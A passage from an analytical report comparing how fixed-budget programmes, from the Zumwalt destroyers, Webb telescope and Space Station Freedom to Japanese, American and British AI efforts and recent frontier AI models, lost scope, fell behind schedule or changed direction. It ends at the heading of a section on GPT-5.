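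In November 2017 the Navy changed the main role of the class from attacking land targets to attacking ships. It now plans to arm the three destroyers with long-range hypersonic missiles, and has removed gun equipment from the first ship to make room for them. The cost figures above exclude the missile programme, so they understate the cost of giving the ships a useful weapon.

The promised saving from a smaller crew largely disappeared. The baseline set a goal of 125 people and a limit of 175, but by 2021 the planned crew was 217. Each Zumwalt costs an estimated $82.7 million a year to operate, in 2005 prices, compared with $48.3 million for an Arleigh Burke. The Navy warns that differences in size and technology make the comparison difficult. The largest gap is in shared engineering support, which a class needs however many ships it has. This support costs $19.3 million per ship for the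 Zumwalts and $2.3 million for the Arleigh Burkes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy DDG-51 and DDG-1000 Destroyer Programs* (2025), the Navy had ordered 94 Arleigh Burkes by 2024, so their support costs are spread over many more ships.

Delivery dates also depended on how complete a ship had to be to count as delivered. The Navy accepted the first ship in May 2016, when its hull and machinery were complete but its combat systems were not. It accepted the finished ship almost four years later, and at the end of 2021 it had still not declared the class ready for operations.

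### The James Webb Space Telescope

In the mid-1990s astronomers proposed a large infrared telescope to follow Hubble. NASA's early plans had an eight-metre mirror, a cost of about $500 million and a launch in 2007. NASA then reduced the mirror to about 6.5 metres, giving up some capability, before it had settled the design or made any large mirror segments. The figures in the table come from NASA and GAO and include operations but not European and Canadian contributions.

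| Date | Estimate ($ billion) | Launch date | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2005 replan | 3.5 | August 2011 | 6.5-metre mirror and four instruments |
| After the 2005 replan | 4.5 | June 2013 | Less testing at short wavelengths |
| 2009 baseline | 5.0 | June 2014 | No major change |
| 2011 replan | 8.8 | October 2018 | No major change |
| 2018 replan | 9.7 | March 2021 | No major change |

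In 2005 NASA found that the James Webb Space Telescope would cost about $1 billion more than planned. It kept the mirror and instruments but simplified assembly and testing, and dropped tests of the complete observatory at wavelengths shorter than 1.7 micrometres. This reduced the cost of testing but added some risk at those wavelengths, where telescopes on the ground also work well.

GAO reported in 2006 that delay caused about half of the $1 billion increase. A late decision to accept a European Ariane 5 rocket added one year, though it saved NASA the price of a launch. Limits on NASA's spending in 2006 and 2007 added another ten months and raised the telescope's cost, while its size stayed the same.

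The James Webb Space Telescope's costs kept rising after NASA set its formal baseline in 2009. In 2010 an independent panel, requested by Senator Barbara Mikulski, found the technical work sound and blamed budgeting and management. The budget had held too little reserve in the years when problems appeared, so managers had paid for them by postponing other work, which then cost more. The panel thought a 2015 launch was possible if NASA spent about $6.5 billion in total and added money immediately.

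NASA did not find the extra money in time. In July 2011 a House subcommittee proposed cancelling the telescope. NASA's new plan that autumn raised the estimate to $8.8 billion, 78 percent above the baseline, and delayed the launch by more than four years. Congress kept the project and capped development spending at $8 billion. NASA preserved some of the telescope's scope by taking part of the increase from its other science programmes.

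The 2011 plan for the James Webb Space Telescope included 13 months of spare time, and the project used all of it. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, found tears in the folding sunshield, and screws and washers came loose from its covers during an acoustic test. By 2018 development costs had passed the $8 billion cap, and Congress had to authorise the project again. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years after the baseline date and at almost twice the baseline cost. All four instruments worked, and the telescope performed better than its specification.

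By 2011 NASA had little left that it could usefully drop. The mirror, sunshield and instruments depended on one another, and much of the expensive hardware already existed. Canada and Europe were supplying instruments, so removing those would have saved NASA little. A smaller mirror could have saved money in 2000, but by 2011 it would have meant paying for a second mirror.

### The order in which programmes give up scope

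In all three programmes, managers first cut things that nobody had started to build. Freedom lost its second phase in 1987, the Navy's planned fleet shrank before the first contract for a ship, and Webb's mirror shrank while it was still a design. These cuts wasted little finished work, but they were also the easiest to overlook, because the later phase of a space station, for example, is still officially part of the plan.

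Tests, spares and support equipment were the next to be cut. Freedom gave up a generator test, a space suit and an airlock, and Webb gave up some testing of the full observatory. The buyer notices such a cut only if something later fails or the work turns out to be necessary. NASA made a small early saving by postponing the station's recycling system, but this led to a larger bill later, even though the station's purpose had not changed.

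Users lost capacity after that. NASA cut Freedom's power for experiments from 50 to 30 kilowatts and its crew from eight to four, but kept a permanent crew on the station and its promises to foreign partners. The Navy first cut the number of ships, since it could use three destroyers but not one without a hull. It gave up the ships' guns later, when the shells had become too expensive.

In each programme, the most visible promise lasted longest: a crewed station, a stealthy destroyer, and a large infrared mirror. Keeping that promise did not guarantee that the result would serve its original purpose. The Navy had given the Zumwalt destroyers a different mission by the time they were complete.

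GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) gives a similar list for current weapons. Programmes under cost pressure generally buy fewer units, reduce promised capabilities and accept deficient systems years late. GAO does not say which of these comes first.

Three cases cannot show how often programmes follow this order. Zumwalt and Freedom are famous because they went badly, and Webb because it was very expensive and then worked. The median weapon programme in McNicol's records bought exactly the quantity planned, and histories are rarely written about such programmes. The three cases also don't isolate the effect of money. The Navy wanted a different ship by 2008, and the Challenger accident of 1986 forced NASA to change its plans for shuttle flights while Freedom was still being designed. Identifying the cuts caused by the budget would require a comparison with programmes that had similar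 technical problems and enough money.

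## Government AI programmes in Japan, the United States and Britain

Japan in 1982, the United States in 1983 and Britain in 2023 each announced a public programme to build AI or the computers to run it. All three programmes had budgets set in advance and later shrank, fell behind schedule or changed direction. The histories of the space station and the Zumwalt do not show how much of a scope cut comes from lack of money. The AI programmes help answer that question because they also lost scope when a technical approach failed or the sponsors' priorities changed.

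### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to last ten years. A new research institute, ICOT, ran it with staff from the computer manufacturers. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American programme that followed, Roland and Shiman (2002) write that much of the ministry's motive was a wish for computers that could translate.

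ICOT based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the rule that ships under repair cannot sail and the fact that a certain ship is under repair, the computer concludes that this ship cannot sail. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* described such inference from large stores of knowledge as the central function of future computers and committed the institute to building a prototype by the end of the project. Its engineers built special machines for this work, some that took one step at a time and others with many processors working in parallel.

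*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. The government did not stop it early, and work continued past the tenth year. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) described a planned follow-on project to readers in the United States. Lack of money is therefore the least likely reason for what ICOT failed to deliver.

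The experts who evaluated the project in 1992 praised its research. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited ICOT with showing that logic could guide the design of hardware and software together, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. Bibel had been in contact with ICOT's researchers, so he was not a complete outsider. The project was meant to produce a new kind of computer, but Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought its most valuable part was the planning, because it brought the leading Japanese experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future.

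Critics complained that the project had no commercial results. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) date its completion to March 1995. In *Japan's technology policy*, they replied to the critics that industrial competitiveness was never the goal and that the government had paid for basic research to benefit the whole world. That is hard to believe of a ministry of trade and industry, but the original aims were so broad that the argument is difficult to settle. ICOT succeeded if judged on basic research, but it fell far short of a computer that could translate.

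The technical approach was probably the main reason for the shortfall. ICOT had based its programming language, machines and software on logic programming, so it could not easily switch to another approach if translation needed one. Today's translation systems learn from examples instead of reasoning from hand-written rules.

The project also made it easier for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to get money for a programme of its own, because many members of Congress feared that Japan would take the lead in advanced computing.

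### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper shaped the American programme. Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund research on chips, parallel computers and AI software and see what became possible. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, he thought naming products in advance was largely futile. Cooper, the agency's director, agreed that the research was uncertain, but he was sure that Congress would pay only for recognisable products and thought DARPA had to name them to get a larger budget.

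As Cooper had wanted, DARPA's plan of October 1983 included a product for each military service: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle. All three depended on advances that nobody had yet made. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need to process images at 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when computers of the time managed 30 to 40 million. In 1984 two members of a panel advising the Pentagon, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed.

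The plan called for about $600 million in its first phase. Roland and Shiman give yearly figures for comparing the plan with what the programme received.

| Fiscal year | Plan ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 | 72% |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 | 69% |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 | 68% |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 | 88% |
| Total | 545 | 406 | 75% |

The shortfall in 1985 came largely from a transfer. DARPA moved its work on gallium arsenide chips and some other projects, along with their funding, to the new missile defence programme. The 1986 cuts resulted from a new law that required automatic reductions across the federal budget. President Reagan exempted missile defence and military pay, so the rest of the Pentagon had to cut more. DARPA's two computing offices took 62 percent of the cuts to the agency's technical offices. The $104 million figure for 1986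 excludes $12 million that Congress had reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

Managers of the AI work spread the cuts evenly, and Carnegie Mellon University got one experimental vehicle instead of the five it had proposed. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, cut the money for prototype machines by less than 4 percent and the money for software, programming tools and performance studies by 86 percent. In 1993 government auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware when the software was still too primitive to make parallel computers useful. The Freedom and Webb programmes had also cut supporting work before the most visible product.

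Budget cuts alone cannot explain why the programme's AI research disappointed, although some participants blamed them for the programme's poor results. AI research lost less than a tenth of its money in 1986 and had more in 1987 than before the cuts, yet it fell furthest short of its promises. The budget for parallel computers dropped from nearly $40 million to about $21 million over the same period, but this work produced the programme's clearest successes. The comparison is imperfect because the missile defence office began paying for some of Squires's projects in 1987, and some of the military products never received the parallel computers they needed.

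### The autonomous land vehicle

DARPA's most public project was a driverless vehicle. The 1983 plan called for it to travel 50 kilometres across open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it found. Clinton Kelly, who managed the work, asked researchers what yearly targets would be reasonable and then raised them by about 20 percent. When the researchers objected, he lowered the targets, but they still thought them too hard.

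In August 1984 Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. It built a white, box-shaped vehicle, three metres high with eight wheels, that found the road with a video camera and later also with a laser scanner.

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of paved road, with up to a quarter of the distance allowed without vision | Covered the distance at 3.5 km/h, 14 percent of it without vision |
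| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h on a sharp bend, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back | Passed |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h and average 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

The vehicle met these targets. In the summer of 1987 it became the first vehicle to drive across country on a route it had planned itself from a digital map, going around gullies, bushes and rocks. It was still far from the original goal of covering 50 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour.

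Vision was much harder than anyone had expected. Martin Marietta's engineers found that the system behaved differently from month to month as the light changed. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the road all disrupted it. The University of Maryland, which wrote the road-following software, needed a new method for each kind of road. The first method failed outdoors. The second was fast but assumed flat ground, and the third could handle hills but not bends. The fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

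The yearly demonstrations made this worse. Martin Marietta needed to avoid a public failure, so it chose methods that would work on its own test track. One obstacle-avoidance program was so specialised for roads that its developers could not test it in a car park. The company ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, which left university researchers little time to try riskier ideas on the vehicle. Those researchers had also started late, because DARPA funded the vehicle before the research meant to improve it. Three of the research groups did not have contracts until well into 1986.

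These yearly targets did not measure progress toward the final goal, because the method used to meet them could not reach it. The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project, and one member complained that Martin Marietta was collecting existing techniques just to put on a show. DARPA dropped the remaining targets and kept the vehicle as a test bed for the researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

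The project was ended mainly for technical reasons, though money played some part. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed and related work would have cost another $5 million to $6 million a year, but these sums were small compared with a programme budget of $132 million. The Army, the intended user, had no requirement for a robot vehicle and had shown little interest in one, so nobody outside DARPA defended the project and it was easy to end.

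Carnegie Mellon continued to develop its own vehicles. A later one, built on an Army truck, used neural networks (programs that learn from examples), a method that the Strategic Computing Initiative had passed over. It reached 62 miles (100 kilometres) an hour on the highway, the speed DARPA had wanted across open country.

### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's battle systems

Political priorities did more damage to the Pilot's Associate. It was meant to be a group of programs that would watch an aircraft's systems, plan its mission and advise the pilot on tactics. A team led by Lockheed gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988, but soon afterwards DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. A presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that the agency build more prototypes that the military could use, and Congress was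 asking for results.

Lockheed's engineers responded by choosing a more conservative design, partly because they worried about making the system respond as fast as a pilot needs. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially a complete success, but Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who worked on it, called the programme a failure. No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

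The Navy's project came closest to its plan. It was to have five expert systems, programs that apply rules learned from human specialists, at the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. By 1987 the first did in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was routinely using it to check which ships were ready to sail. Work on the second began almost a year late, probably because of the budget, and work on the other three did not begin until 1988.

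Lack of money delayed this project, but the project was still useful. Roland and Shiman attribute its usefulness to how the Navy took part. Naval officers set the requirements and tested each version on the same data that reached the real headquarters, so the developers learned early what the staff needed. Each of the five systems could also be useful without the others, unlike the parts of the driverless vehicle.

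### From machine intelligence to fast computers

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He believed that AI was possible but that existing ideas could not achieve it, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He preferred to fund whatever was already advancing, which he thought was parallel computing. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

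In 1989 Squires wrote a plan for a second phase of the programme, which DARPA never published. The plan still included machine intelligence, but as part of software instead of as a separate level in its hierarchy. DARPA issued its last annual report on the programme in 1988 and never formally told Congress what had become of the original goals. The Navy set a new baseline for the Zumwalt after its fleet shrank, whereas DARPA let its old baseline lapse.

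Scientists, several federal agencies and Senator Al Gore called for faster computers and better networks, and the High Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991. The government had requested $638 million for this work in fiscal year 1992, several times the most the Strategic Computing Initiative had received in any year. Squires's parallel computers became the core of DARPA's share. The Strategic Computing Initiative ended on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion. If funding had stayed at the planned $150 million a year until then, the total would have been about $1.35 billion.

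This change of direction is the clearest case of a political aim replacing a technical one, but Schwartz had already cut AI because he thought it had stalled, before Congress voted for high-performance computing. The government was not short of money for computing, since it was about to spend far more. The end of the Cold War also mattered, because plans for intelligent weapons had less appeal once politicians worried more about competition from Japan than about the Soviet Union.

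The programme met its numerical goals for speech recognition, and by 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped train about 100 people with doctorates and 120 with master's degrees in computer science. The programme also paid for wider access to a service that made chips from designs researchers sent in over a network. In 1990 Congress grouped the military's robotics work in one office, and DARPA soon began new projects on driverless ground vehicles, this time with the Army's money and support. DARPA's contests for driverless cars in the 2000s helped start the self-driving car industry.

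Other results were less durable. Thinking Machines, whose parallel computers were among the programme's best-known products, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA had been accused of favouring the company and Intel over other suppliers.

### Britain's public AI computing

British ministers have promised computers for researchers rather than a particular AI system, so they have faced little of the technical risk that troubled Japan and the United States. In October 2023 the University of Edinburgh announced that it would host an exascale supercomputer, a machine able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The university said it would be 50 times faster than any existing machine in the country (Scottish Financial Review, *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m*, 2025). A month later the government announced the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing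 power for AI research.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 withdrew £1.3 billion from the two projects that summer, according to ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government*. In its June 2025 spending review, it restored most of the supercomputer's funding and promised the research resource more money than before.

| | Promised before the 2024 election | After the cuts of 2024 | After June 2025 |
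|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | About £800 million | Nothing | Up to £750 million |
| AI Research Resource | About £800 million | About £300 million | A further £1 billion |

The last figure comes from *Edinburgh Supercomputer Receives £750m Funding Boost for AI and Scientific Research*, an article on the technology news site Quantum Zeitgeist, and is less certain than the others.

Explaining the cuts, officials told ITPro that the government faced billions of pounds of unfunded commitments, and ministers said their predecessors had never properly allocated the £800 million. If so, the earlier government had announced the projects without a budget, and the cuts were not a response to cost growth, because neither project had overrun. Anyone judging a proposed national project to build advanced AI would also have to check whether its budget had been allocated.

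Politics also played a part, but a change of party cannot explain everything, because the same government cancelled the supercomputer and brought it back within a year. In 2024 the government said it would consider future spending on computing as part of a new AI plan, which it had asked the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to lead. The cuts were therefore partly a pause while ministers decided what they wanted, and nobody claimed that the machine would not work.

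The university had already spent £31 million on the project when the government cancelled it. Some of that money may not have been wasted, since the new machine will also be at the university's computing centre. EPCC's *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) calls it the next National Supercomputer, and the Scottish Government's *Case Study* still describes it as capable of exascale performance, so the most important performance target officially remains. The budget is now up to £750 million instead of about £800 million, and two more years of inflation will reduce its real value further.

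The lasting effect has been delay. Builders broke ground in June 2026, nearly three years after the first announcement. The Scottish Government expected the service to begin in mid-2027. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) says the site will be finished "next autumn", which probably means autumn 2027, a further delay of some months. Delay does more harm in computing than in most kinds of construction, because a machine that would be among the world's fastest in one year may be ordinary a few years later.

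Smaller machines are filling part of the gap. Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London are each leading a new national computing service. According to the University of Edinburgh's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower*, all four were expected to be open to researchers by autumn 2026. Edinburgh's share cost £19.5 million, less than 3 percent of the supercomputer's budget.

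## Delayed, reduced and abandoned frontier models

Weapon designers start from a specification, such as a range or a top speed, and the cost depends on how hard it is to meet. Developers of frontier models work in roughly the opposite order, setting aside a quantity of compute, training the model and then finding out what it can do. If the model disappoints, the accounts may show no cost growth, but outsiders see a late release, a more modest name or no release.

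The press has reported in detail on three such projects: OpenAI's Orion, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. All three missed an expected date, and the main reported reason each time was that the model was not good enough.

### A training run as a fixed-budget project

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In post-training, the developer trains it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute, and the developer has to choose the model's size before starting it.

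Suppose a developer reserves 100,000 chips for 100 days and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 percent of the peak speed of a chip rated at 10^15, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the whole run has

100,000 × 8,640,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

If failures stop the machines for a fifth of the time, the team gets 2.8 × 10^26 operations unless it can keep the chips for another 25 days.

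OpenAI staff described the training of GPT-4.5 in an April 2025 podcast. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automatic summary that may contain errors, they began work about a year before the run started and planned it around a new cluster of chips. New hardware failed often at first and less often later. The team started the run with many problems unsolved, and for a while could not explain several faults that all turned out to come from a bug in a widely used software library. Notes on the same podcast, titled *GPT 4.5*, quote OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to spread the training over several.

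The final run is also only part of the cost. A developer runs many smaller experiments first. These used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. A run that goes badly can therefore use up compute meant for experiments without raising the company's total spending. Similarly, one NASA mission's overrun delayed another.

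### Why skills are harder to predict than training error

Developers decide how large a run to attempt with the help of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller runs. A common form is

L = L₀ + k ÷ C^b

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and k and b are constants. If b is 0.15, ten times as much compute reduces the removable error by 29 percent. If the developer then loses a fifth of that compute to failures, the reduction is still 27 percent. By this measure, moderate losses of compute hardly matter, and an outsider would have little chance of detecting them in the finished model.

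Customers pay for models that can fix software or answer questions correctly, but those skills do not improve smoothly as the average error falls. This is partly because many tasks need a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 82 percent of the time. The average error also covers all kinds of text, so it can fall without much change in the few predictions that matter for a given task.

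Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 standard tests from an earlier study to see how often skills improve predictably as a model's error falls. Performance improved smoothly and predictably in 18 of them (39 percent). In the others it was noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly. The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure error. On one question-answering test, models trained on one collection of text looked better when the researchers measured error on web pages, and worse when they measured it on computer code.

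Other researchers have found a closer link between error and skill. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that two models trained on the same data to a similar error perform about equally well on later tests, even if their designs differ. A review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion but adds that skills can be hard to predict. These findings help a developer choose between two designs, but not predict what a much larger model will be able to do. They also no longer apply when developers change their training data, as they do from one generation to the next.

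Better forecasting methods may narrow the gap. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network that learns from the test results of many models. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional formula. Lourie and colleagues also limit their claim to current practice, and the models in one of their two datasets had at most a billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), far fewer than frontier models have. Their results show that skill forecasts often fail in academic experiments, but frontier developers may do better with unpublished methods.

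### Orion and GPT-4.5

In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's next major model, planned as GPT-5 and code-named Orion, was behind schedule. OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* summarises the article. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had made at least two large training runs, and each ran into new problems. People close to the project said that Orion was better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of keeping it running. The newspaper estimated that a six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone.

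Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in February 2025 that the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5, in a post that the commentator Alan D. Thompson reproduces. The model came out on 27 February, about eight months after the date Microsoft had expected. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* called it a research preview and the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". Altman called it "a giant, expensive model", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). It cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers in the long term.

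OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed that GPT-4.5 had fallen short. In *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn't Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said the model performed as OpenAI had projected, based on all its earlier models, for a tenfold increase in compute. He also said that stopping, examining and restarting a run was normal, and that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4. In OpenAI's comparisons, users preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60 percent of the time for everyday questions and almost 70 percent for professional work.

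Chen had an obvious reason to defend the model, but an outside estimate supports him on the size of the improvement. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded what the trend predicted for a model with ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4.

Both accounts could be true. The run may have produced the improvement its compute implied, while smaller and cheaper models improved faster. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is his inference, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

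Whether OpenAI cut the project's scope depends on what it originally planned. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more compute for each whole-number step in the GPT series, so a tenfold increase fits the name GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks the model was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Chen said that OpenAI chooses names to match the performance trend. A developer that names a model after testing it can pick a name that fits the result, much as the Pentagon could once avoid a reported breach by approving a new baseline.

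### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta released smaller models in its Llama 4 family in April 2025 while still working on the largest, Behemoth. In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth again. According to Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), Meta had first moved the release to June and now expected it in the "fall or later". RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model* reports that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that staff asked whether it was better enough than earlier versions to justify releasing it.

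Epoch AI lists Behemoth among the few models trained with more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, so a small compute allocation does not explain the delay. It adds that Behemoth did not clearly beat competitors' best models on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems. The evidence on the schedule is weaker because Meta had never publicly committed to a date, and both the original date and the delay come from people who spoke to one newspaper.

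### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's case has the best evidence, because the company made a public promise and later publicly withdrew it. At its developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Pro would be available in June, but it was not released that month. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) describes a July Bloomberg report that the model was weak at coding. Google had added more programming examples to the training data in late June, but the results improved less than it had hoped, and it was reportedly restarting the training process. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 4 percent on 16 July.

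华尔街见闻's *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, a Chinese commentary on the Bloomberg report, gave bureaucracy, a shortage of compute and the loss of staff as other explanations. These could all be true, and a shortage of compute could have made it harder to correct the model quickly. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Google might have shelved the model and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

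A Google spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the company no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model, the same day and offered it first to selected partners. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* interprets the cancellation as a decision to concentrate on Gemini 4. The decision probably freed people and chips, but the earlier reports suggest that Google made it because the coding results were poor.

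Google recovered quickly. In August it ranked eighth among developers on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In November it released two more capable Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, and Neon ranked third among all models on a newer version of that index, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app after about seven weeks. Argon was not a failed project, since it was released and then replaced by a better model, but its replacement shows how little time a late model has to be useful. The Air Force still wanted its KC-46 tankers when they were more than a year late, but a developer has little reason to finish an AI model that its next model will surpass within months.

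### Causes of the changes

| Project | Expected | Outcome | Main cause reported | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | GPT-5, around mid-2024 | Released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | Disappointing results relative to running cost | Anonymous sources for the date and problems, and OpenAI denied a shortfall |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | June 2025, after an earlier delay | "Fall or later", as of May 2025 | Disappointing results | Anonymous sources for both the date and the problems |
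| Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | Abandoned by September 2026 | Disappointing coding, followed by a change of strategy | Date and cancellation public, causes from anonymous sources |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons after internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026.

The money problem with Orion was the cost of running it, and nobody reported that OpenAI lacked the money to train it. In that respect Orion was closer to Japan's Fifth Generation project than to Space Station Freedom, although OpenAI, unlike the Japanese engineers, could change its technical approach within months.

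A shortage of compute may still have affected these projects without appearing in the table. Developers usually deal with it before training starts, by choosing a smaller model or running fewer experiments, so there is no missed target to report.

The three cases cannot show how often frontier models are late or reduced. Developers do not publish baselines, and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* notes that the model's size, design, training data and training methods remained secret even after its release. Most of what outsiders know about delays comes from leaks, and the people who leak may be unhappier than their colleagues. Projects that finish on time probably attract fewer reports because they give reporters less to write about, but companies can also drop projects before anyone outside hears of them. Nobody has counted the on-time projects or the ones dropped in private, so the cases cannot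 be turned into a rate comparable to McNicol's 19 percent of weapon programmes cancelled.

### Planned increases in training cost

A developer that plans to spend more on each generation of models and keeps to that plan has no cost growth in the sense used for weapons programmes. News reports often describe the rising price of AI models as cost growth even so. The next table uses invented figures.

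| | Cost ($ million) | Compared with the previous model | Compared with its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | | 1.0 |
| Second model, as planned | 350 | 3.5 times | 1.0 |
| Second model, after a failed run | 500 | 5 times | 1.43 |

The increase from $100 million to $350 million was deliberate, so only the last $150 million is cost growth. An outsider who knew just the two final costs would see a fivefold increase. Orion's cost growth also depends on what OpenAI originally planned. If each of its two or more runs cost half a billion dollars, OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on them. At $1 billion, cost growth would be 100 percent if OpenAI had planned one run and zero if it had expected to need two.

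Published cost trends combine planned and unplanned increases. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). They spread the price of chips over their useful life, so the estimate does not show the cash a developer spends when it buys them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. These last two rates are consistent because chips also deliver about 1.5 times more performance per dollar each year.

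Another chart of Epoch AI's data, by the writer Dror Poleg, suggests slower growth. It tracks the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive training run to date, which rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised it about 18 times, and growth of 3.5 times a year about 65 times. The chart covers only models with a cost estimate, so it may miss some of the most expensive runs. Even so, the rates differ too much to justify extending any one of them far into the future.

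Company-wide budgets also grow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. A training run has a fixed allocation of compute, but its sponsor may have several times as much to allocate the next year, an increase that the managers of Freedom and Webb could not count on.

### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

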